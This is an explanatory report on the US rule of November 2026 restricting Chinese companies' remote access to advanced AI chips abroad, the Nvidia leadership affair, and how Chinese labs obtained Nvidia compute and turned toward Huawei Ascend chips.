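# US chip restrictions and Chinese AI labs' move to Huawei Ascend processors, November 2026

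## The events of November 2026 and the background to them

In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in data centres outside China, and Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, stopped selling such chips to China. By the end of the month, journalists and commentators were arguing that these steps would speed up Chinese AI developers' move to Chinese-made chips, above all Huawei's Ascend processors.

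*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), published by the news agency AFP on 27 November, describes the Chinese labs Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as slowly catching up with their US rivals, and warns that the fallout from a scandal at Nvidia could slow them. It cites experts who say that tighter US restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term, and so give Beijing another reason to speed up the development of its own advanced semiconductors.

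Other coverage that week was similar. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported on 25 November that the curbs would probably slow Chinese AI and were pushing firms towards homegrown alternatives. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, went further in a newsletter of 29 November, describing Huawei as central to what Chinese AI will have left once American supplies are gone. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quoted Chinese analysts who expected some loss of computing power and thought demand for cheap AI services could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

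These claims differ in strength. Beijing can have a better reason to develop chips even if no lab moves its work onto them, and a lab that gives up Nvidia does not have to choose Huawei. Cambricon and Baidu also have AI chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The internet company Alibaba has them too, and in September its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

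### AI chips and the companies involved

A modern AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them at the same time. An AI chip is a processor designed for this work, which makes it much less flexible than an ordinary processor.

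Training produces the model's weights. The chips run a piece of text through the unfinished model, measure how badly it predicts the next fragment, adjust every weight slightly, and repeat this over trillions of fragments. Inference is running the finished model for users, with the weights fixed. Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, and they must constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, but it continues for as long as people use the model.

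"Compute" means the computing power available for either job. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 30 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand H100s would need about 78 days to train this model, and ten thousand would need about eight. A lab with fewer or slower chips can still train it, but training takes longer and the lab can try fewer ideas in a year. Analysts often convert a company's mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

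Arithmetic speed is of little use if the weights arrive too slowly. When a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory for every fragment it produces. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so a model whose weights fill 70 gigabytes can produce at most about 48 fragments a second for that user. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which manufacturers stack layers of memory and mount the stack right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and China has trouble obtaining it.

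Nvidia designs its processors and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei, best known abroad for telephone networks and smartphones, also designs its own AI chips and depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry, to make them. US controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2018, and Hugging Face dates their wider use to 2024 and 2025.

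The three labs in the AFP report buy and rent compute. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, develops the GLM models. By June 2026 it was catching up with US companies in cybersecurity models, according to *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026). DeepSeek is a Hangzhou lab affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3, which drew wide attention in July 2026.

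Besides American chips, these labs have used the output of American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves compute because those answers are cleaner training data than raw text from the internet. Anthropic, an American lab, has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and extract their abilities. How much the labs owe to distillation is disputed. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports the accusation but also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thinks Kimi is too good for distillation to explain its performance. American labs were tightening their defences against distillation in the same weeks that Washington restricted chips, so if Chinese models now fall behind,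 it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from each measure.

### US chip controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Fortune (2026) notes that Washington also limited exports of the tools for making such chips. A year later the administration extended the ban to slower versions that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limit, and in December 2024 it added HBM. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the less powerful chips that Nvidia and its American rival AMD still sold in China, which Nvidia said cost it $5.5 billion. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* recounts that Beijing then banned American AI chips to promote domestic ones. That autumn the White House stopped Nvidia from selling China the B30A, a cut-down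 member of its newer Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder. In December 2025, however, it agreed to license sales of the older H200, and Beijing gave several Chinese companies only conditional approval to buy it, Egypt Independent reported. Meanwhile, some Chinese companies trained their models on Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, which the export ban did not prevent.

Washington was already divided over whether such controls hold Huawei back or help it. White House officials defended the H200 sales as a way to slow down Huawei and other Chinese firms, according to Semafor. Their reasoning is the reverse of the November argument, since if American chips sold in China take customers from Huawei, withholding the chips gives those customers back. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues instead that Huawei's position is "evidence that the controls are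 working". Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, calls the controls a blockade that became a catalyst. Beijing's own ban complicates all of these positions, because a Chinese lab that moved to Ascend in 2025 may have been following its own government's instructions as much as reacting to Washington.

### The Huang affair

The restrictions of November 2026 followed a scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive. Press reports alleged an undisclosed relationship between Huang and Alice Huang, who is no relation and who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. A US intelligence memo reported by The New York Times suggested that China may have recruited Alice Huang as a spy. As of 13 November, the Trump administration was still investigating and had not reached that conclusion, according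 to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). Investigators had also examined whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which the company denies. Jensen Huang later told Congress that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang confidential information and had not thought she was a Chinese agent. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Beijing called the spy claims "purely unsubstantiated" and a pretext for "technology blockades", according to *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026). Although the allegations were unresolved, the affair changed the politics of chip exports. Huang had been one of the most prominent opponents of tough limits on sales to China, and the story linked those sales to possible espionage. Members of Congress from both parties used it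 to press for tighter controls, according to *Nvidia scandal puts US-China AI rivalry under spotlight ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### From the resignation to the hearings

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that, by 12 November, some Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity outside China. Washington had not yet reacted to the scandal, but the companies feared it would lead to limits on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without importing them.

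Huang resigned that Thursday, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a consensus was growing in Congress for restricting chip exports to China. On Friday 13 November shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell. Cambricon was heading for a gain of about 22 per cent over the week and Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, for 7 per cent, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). Investors were betting that the labs would be worse off and the domestic chip companies better off, the same outcome that AFP's experts would describe two weeks later. The share prices reflected only expectations, because nobody had yet had time to move a model from one kind of chip to another.

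On Monday 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in third countries. It took effect on 19 November. The timing was delicate because Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in China that week. The rule came four days after the scandal, which is very little time to draft a regulation of this kind, and some policymakers had already described overseas rental as a loophole. This suggests that the scandal hastened the rule more than it caused it.

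Nvidia halted its AI chip sales to China on 17 November. Two days later, Alibaba announced strong growth in its cloud business but warned that the new rules could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. The Wall Street Journal's *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (2026) described the cut-off as a blow to Beijing's AI ambitions.

On 23 November, after Huang had been gone for eleven days, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board, which had earlier ruled out his return, said it had received input from senior levels of the US government. Trump later told CNBC that he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) calls Huang's exit a firing, whereas most reports call it a resignation. The BIS rule stayed in force after his return, and Huawei was convicted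 in the United States on 24 November.

The press reports about the Chinese labs appeared over the next few days. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the chip rule and the American labs' measures against distillation as a joint attack on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. On 26 November The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) made the same connection, citing unnamed sources, and AFP's report followed a day later. Most of this coverage concerned what the labs stood to lose, and mentioned the move to Chinese chips as a consequence that analysts expected.

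On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Republican Representative Michael McCaul said the same day that he expected bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress.

Huang testified to the House in private for nearly twelve hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement he said that "national security must set the boundaries" and denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). Under questioning he conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He said Nvidia had not known, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, and a Republican senator has since demanded the Commerce Department letters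 that would show what the government had told the company. The concession was a retreat from years of public assurances that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China, as CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* points out. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reported on 5 December.

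The Senate Banking Committee then held a public hearing on 3 December. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

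## What the US rule of 16 November restricts

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires suppliers to get a US licence before providing advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries to produce advanced chips for designers in certain countries. BIS will decide case by case whether to license data centres that serve Chinese companies, so how much compute Chinese labs lose depends partly on how many licences it grants.

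The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, which the government never enforced. The new rule's text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", in line with a recent executive order.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Chinese companies already needed a US licence to buy these chips, even for use outside China. The requirement dates from November 2023 and covers any buyer that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent company is. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the requirement still applied after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, because it was older than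 that rule. Some exporters had been unsure about this.

In January 2009 BIS said in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab that could not buy a thousand H100s for a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully.

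The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, closes this route by restricting the chips rather than by treating the rental as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to or for a company headquartered in China. US law covers a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Norway through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS kept the worldwide scope of that rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

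Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller who never asks whom a data centre serves is therefore taking a risk. BIS expects sellers, data centres and foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Putting a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese customer does not avoid the restriction, because it also covers indirect access.

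The customer's nationality depends on where it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, have their headquarters. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The same test applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

The control also covers chips that are already abroad. In export law, a "transfer" includes a change in how someone uses an item within the same foreign country, even if the item never moves. A Norwegian data centre that bought 2,000 H100s for European customers would therefore need a licence to rent half of them to a Chinese lab two years later. A company that had bought the chips from the data centre would need one too, because the control applies even if the current holder took no part in the first sale.

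Suppliers also cannot use the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from US export controls if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 per cent for most destinations. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the controls by putting a restricted chip into an expensive foreign server and arguing that the server is mostly foreign.

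BIS made one exception to the control, for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

### The threshold in chips

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. BIS introduced the measure in its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Multiplying by bit length allows a fair comparison between chips, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

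Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 989.5 × 16, or 15,832 TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758 chips. The limit is much lower in numbers of newer chips:

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | about 758 |
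| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in the GB300 system | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia made Blackwell Ultra unusually fast on 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for inference, and this speed determines the chip's TPP. On 16-bit numbers, which developers have long used for training, it performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second. Two hundred Blackwell Ultras therefore supply about a third less 16-bit computing than 758 H100s, although both groups are at the same legal limit.

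A lab with 758 H100s could train the 30-billion-weight model described earlier in about 103 days. A model that needed a hundred times as much computation would take about 28 years. A Chinese lab that stays below the threshold can therefore run experiments, train small models and serve a modest number of users, but it cannot train a model of the largest size on that capacity.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one cluster. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing they supply to Chinese customers separate from the rest. It also names the threshold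 and the method of adding up sites as important subjects for public comment.

### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends instead on where the chips are going, so it applies even if no Chinese company will use them and even if the shipment is small. For example, a supplier now needs a licence to sell a Malaysian bank a few dozen advanced chips for the bank's own use. BIS says it chose these countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips are more likely than usual to end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Earlier licence requirements for other countries, including Russia and much of the Middle East, still apply.

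Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in south-east Asia, because they can still equip a data centre there without waiting for a licence. They still cannot freely use it to serve Chinese labs, because the control on data centres with Chinese customers applies worldwide and has no exemption for American owners.

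For the Chinese labs, the rule mainly affects future supply. Most of the small rental companies that could have opened in Singapore or Malaysia to serve them would not have been American, and the US government can now examine such a company before it receives any chips.

BIS also put pressure on governments, saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system. Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. Its government said within two days that data centres there must comply, while analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)).

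### Chips designed in China and made abroad

The rule also affects chips other than Nvidia's. A Chinese company can design its own AI chip and order it from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. The foundry may find it hard to tell what the chip is for or who is behind the order.

In January 2025 BIS addressed this problem with a presumption, set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries, and the companies that package and test finished chips, must assume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They could do so in three ways, which BIS (2026) summarised in April: the designer was on a list of approved companies, the designer met the criteria for an "authorised" designer, or an approved packaging company vouched for the chip. A packager did this mainly by confirming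 that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. Many phone and car chips could pass that test, but few powerful AI chips could.

The November rule leaves fewer of these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located, and the restrictions apply to countries where exporting AI chips requires a licence. The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reported that Washington had sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It expected the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging firms, which had used the fast track to process foreign designers' orders quickly.

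The rule's obvious target is a Chinese designer with a shell company in Singapore. Previously, the designer's order could go through on an approved packager's confirmation alone. Now the foundry may have to apply for a licence, and BIS can then ask who owns the designer. Legitimate Singaporean designers face the same obstacle, at least until they obtain approval.

Huawei loses little from this change because SMIC makes its Ascend chips in China. Chinese rivals that had hoped to manufacture abroad are more exposed to it. If they turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines.

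### Deadlines and existing contracts

The rule took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS had not asked for public comments first. Derek Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page text as an "interim final rule", which applies immediately and which the agency can amend later. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Some shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have a 30-day grace period.

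Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more than the permitted computing power may continue to do so for 90 days, until 17 February 2027. After that they must have a licence or "face future export restrictions". This wording is unusual because the threat to the operator's future supply of chips is clearer than the threat of a penalty for continuing the old service. That would be serious for a company that wants to buy each new generation of Nvidia chips, but might matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs. The government could still try to punish such an operator under other provisions.

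Nscale, a London company that rents out AI computing, is an early test of the rule. It must apply for a licence to keep giving ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, remote access to Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland, Bloomberg reported on 19 November. The requirement applies even though neither country is in Asia or on the list of five. ByteDance at one time provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue, and the news came as the company was preparing a $35 billion US stock market listing, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*.

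### Who wrote the rule

Officials outside BIS wrote the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the Commerce Department was finalising the rule. The two accounts could both be true if BIS prepared a draft that the White House and the Treasury then replaced or rewrote.

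Other departments wrote the rule's definitions, but the rule is just as binding because BIS issued it under its own legal powers. The authorship could matter in practice because BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret those definitions when they decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system.

### Data centres that served Chinese companies before November

BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If some of those projects already broke the law, their operators could face penalties for business they did years ago, and the 90-day period would not protect them.

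The operators' best defence is BIS's own statements. Wiley Rein concludes from the opinions of 2009 and 2014 that US controls did not bar data centres from serving Chinese customers remotely before November 2026. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". An operator could argue that BIS had to extend the controls to rentals because the existing ones did not cover them.

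The government would have a better case against some operators than others. Since 2023 it has required a licence for chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, so an operator that was secretly Chinese-owned could not rely on the old opinions about cloud computing. BIS had also started adding remote-access conditions to its licensing policy. Its January 2026 rule on sales of H200-class chips to China, in the Federal Register (2026), required buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A company that broke a condition of its licence would be in a weak position, much weaker than that of a company that lawfully bought chips without such conditions and openly rented them to a Chinese lab.

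### Difficult cases and possible loopholes

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). He also called it a step, and BIS would still find it difficult to stop several arrangements.

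The control applies to a Singapore subsidiary if its ultimate parent is in China. It therefore covers Nscale's contract with Spring, ByteDance's unit in Singapore. It is less clear whether the control covers a company that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent. On a literal reading, the company is no longer Chinese, even if its founders and most of its engineers remain in Beijing. BIS could argue that the real headquarters are wherever the managers run the company, but it would have to prove this, and the landlord would have to have known or suspected it.

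The exemption for recommender systems also matters for ByteDance. TikTok needs a great deal of computing to choose videos for its users, and the exemption seems to allow a company that rents out chips to supply it. The same chips can later be used to train a language model. BIS requires rental companies to investigate their customers, but a company that rents out whole machines often cannot see what the customer runs on them. It could restrict their use in the contract or insist on monitoring, though the customer might refuse monitoring to protect trade secrets.

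The operator of a data centre needs no licence to rent a lab 700 H100s, but does need one if the lab adds another 100, because the total then exceeds the threshold. On its face, the threshold measures the power of the chips and not the length of the rental, so the operator could rent out 700 H100s for five years without a licence but would need one to rent out 800 for a week.

The rule is less clear about whether the limit applies when two Chinese labs each rent 500 H100s in the same building, since they exceed it only when counted together. In the rule's introduction, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. A cautious provider would add the two labs' chips together, at least until BIS explains how it counts them.

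The control may not cover data centres inside the United States. Companies need a licence to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country, and keeping a chip in Virginia involves none of these. The rule's summary accordingly refers to overseas data centres. The US government could supervise American data centre operators more easily than foreign ones, but a Chinese lab renting from an American operator would get the same computing power.

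The most promising way around the threshold is probably to rent from several companies. A lab could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies in five countries, for a total of 3,500. The limit applies to the combined total only if the sites are linked; otherwise each site is below it, and each company may not know about the others. This would suit inference, because a lab can put a copy of its finished model at every site and send each user to whichever one is free. Training a single large model would be much harder, because exchanging results over long distances is slow, and the connections between the sites would be evidence that they were linked.

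## How Chinese companies obtained Nvidia computing power

Before November 2026, Chinese companies obtained Nvidia computing power by buying chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China, acquiring smuggled chips, or renting chips in data centres abroad. The law treats these methods differently, though news reports often conflate them. In addition to Washington's restrictions, Beijing kept most of the licensed chips out of China, and Nvidia cut back its own sales and its partners' rentals.

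### Licensed purchases

The H20 and the H200 belong to Hopper, the same generation of Nvidia chips as the H100. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits by reducing its arithmetic speed to about 15 per cent of the H100's, but kept its memory fast, at about 4 terabytes a second. For a single user, an H20 can therefore run a 70-gigabyte model faster than an H100, at up to 57 tokens (fragments of text) a second compared with 48. Training depends much more on arithmetic speed, so a lab would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

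The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and better memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that both chips exceed the export threshold for processing performance by a factor of almost ten. Selling the H200 to China was therefore a much larger concession than selling the H20.

In the summer of 2025 the US government lifted its April block on the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. The US government wanted 25 per cent of the revenue from the H200. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China, so that the government could collect its share as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). An import tariff avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

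From January 2026, BIS reviewed H200 export applications case by case. According to IFP, exporters had to show that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips, and reviewers had to refuse the licence if they thought it would. The chips also had to be tested independently in the United States (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)). Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

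Beijing then let in only a small part of what these companies could have bought. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Information had reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference, which suggests Beijing was rationing the chips according to where Chinese alternatives were weakest.

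Companies also could not easily use the chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that the city lacks the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. At a more realistic price of $30,000, it would have paid for about 80,000. So either most of the stockpile dates from earlier quarters, Nvidia had not yet recorded it as sold, or the two sources overstated it. If the sources were right, Beijing was holding back the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, because the stockpiled chips have the same arithmetic speed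 as the H100.

Nvidia stopped these sales itself. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia still held some US licences, so the law did not force it to stop. The November rule had come out the day before, and on the day of the call the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls, so political caution was probably one reason. Nvidia also had little commercial reason to send more chips to customers who could not import the ones already in Hong Kong.

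Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia cards that need no special permission. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at the list price of nearly $12,000 each. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 2 million, with deliveries expected only after 2026. Nvidia makes these cards for workstations, and they suit simpler AI jobs. The orders show that the companies were so short of computing power that they were prepared to spend many times Nvidia's quarterly H200 revenue from China on a much weaker product.

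### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling range from a few dozen chips to more than a million, depending on what researchers accept as evidence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade, is among the most cautious. Chinese government records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers were companies without the usual credentials, and the chips were part of much larger contracts. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, Kondi also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These totals almost certainly understate the trade, as Kondi acknowledges, because they include only chips explicitly named in documents, and competent smugglers avoid naming them.

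The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* that far more restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s.

Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

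SemiAnalysis therefore looks at prices. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. The firm concludes that at least $11 billion of AI servers took such routes that year. The prices are good evidence that many AI servers were crossing the border, but they do not show whether the sellers had licences. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and the licensed H200s also travelled through the United States. Some of the trade that looks like smuggling may therefore have been legal. The firm also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check.

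The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had already judged in its 2025 study *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling was probably extensive enough to undermine the controls significantly.

Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects designed around restricted Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 chips with a combined value of more than 23 billion yuan, or about $3.2 billion (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026)). The buyers included local government ventures, universities and regional computing centres, so demand for Nvidia chips extended well beyond the famous technology companies.

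That sum includes buildings, power systems and planned installations, so it does not measure the value of smuggled chips. The operator of one site in Gansu, a north-western province, expected thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. Some chips may also have been bought legally. Nvidia could sell the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to China until October 2023, and licensed H200s entered the country in 2026.

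The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34 per cent of Chinese AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The two statements could both be roughly accurate, because Huang was describing Nvidia's own ability to sell data-centre chips, whereas IDC counted the chips that reached the market.

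Several specific accusations remain unproven. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and carried into China. DeepSeek did not comment. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it (China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026)). Huang's later concession to Congress does not confirm that report.

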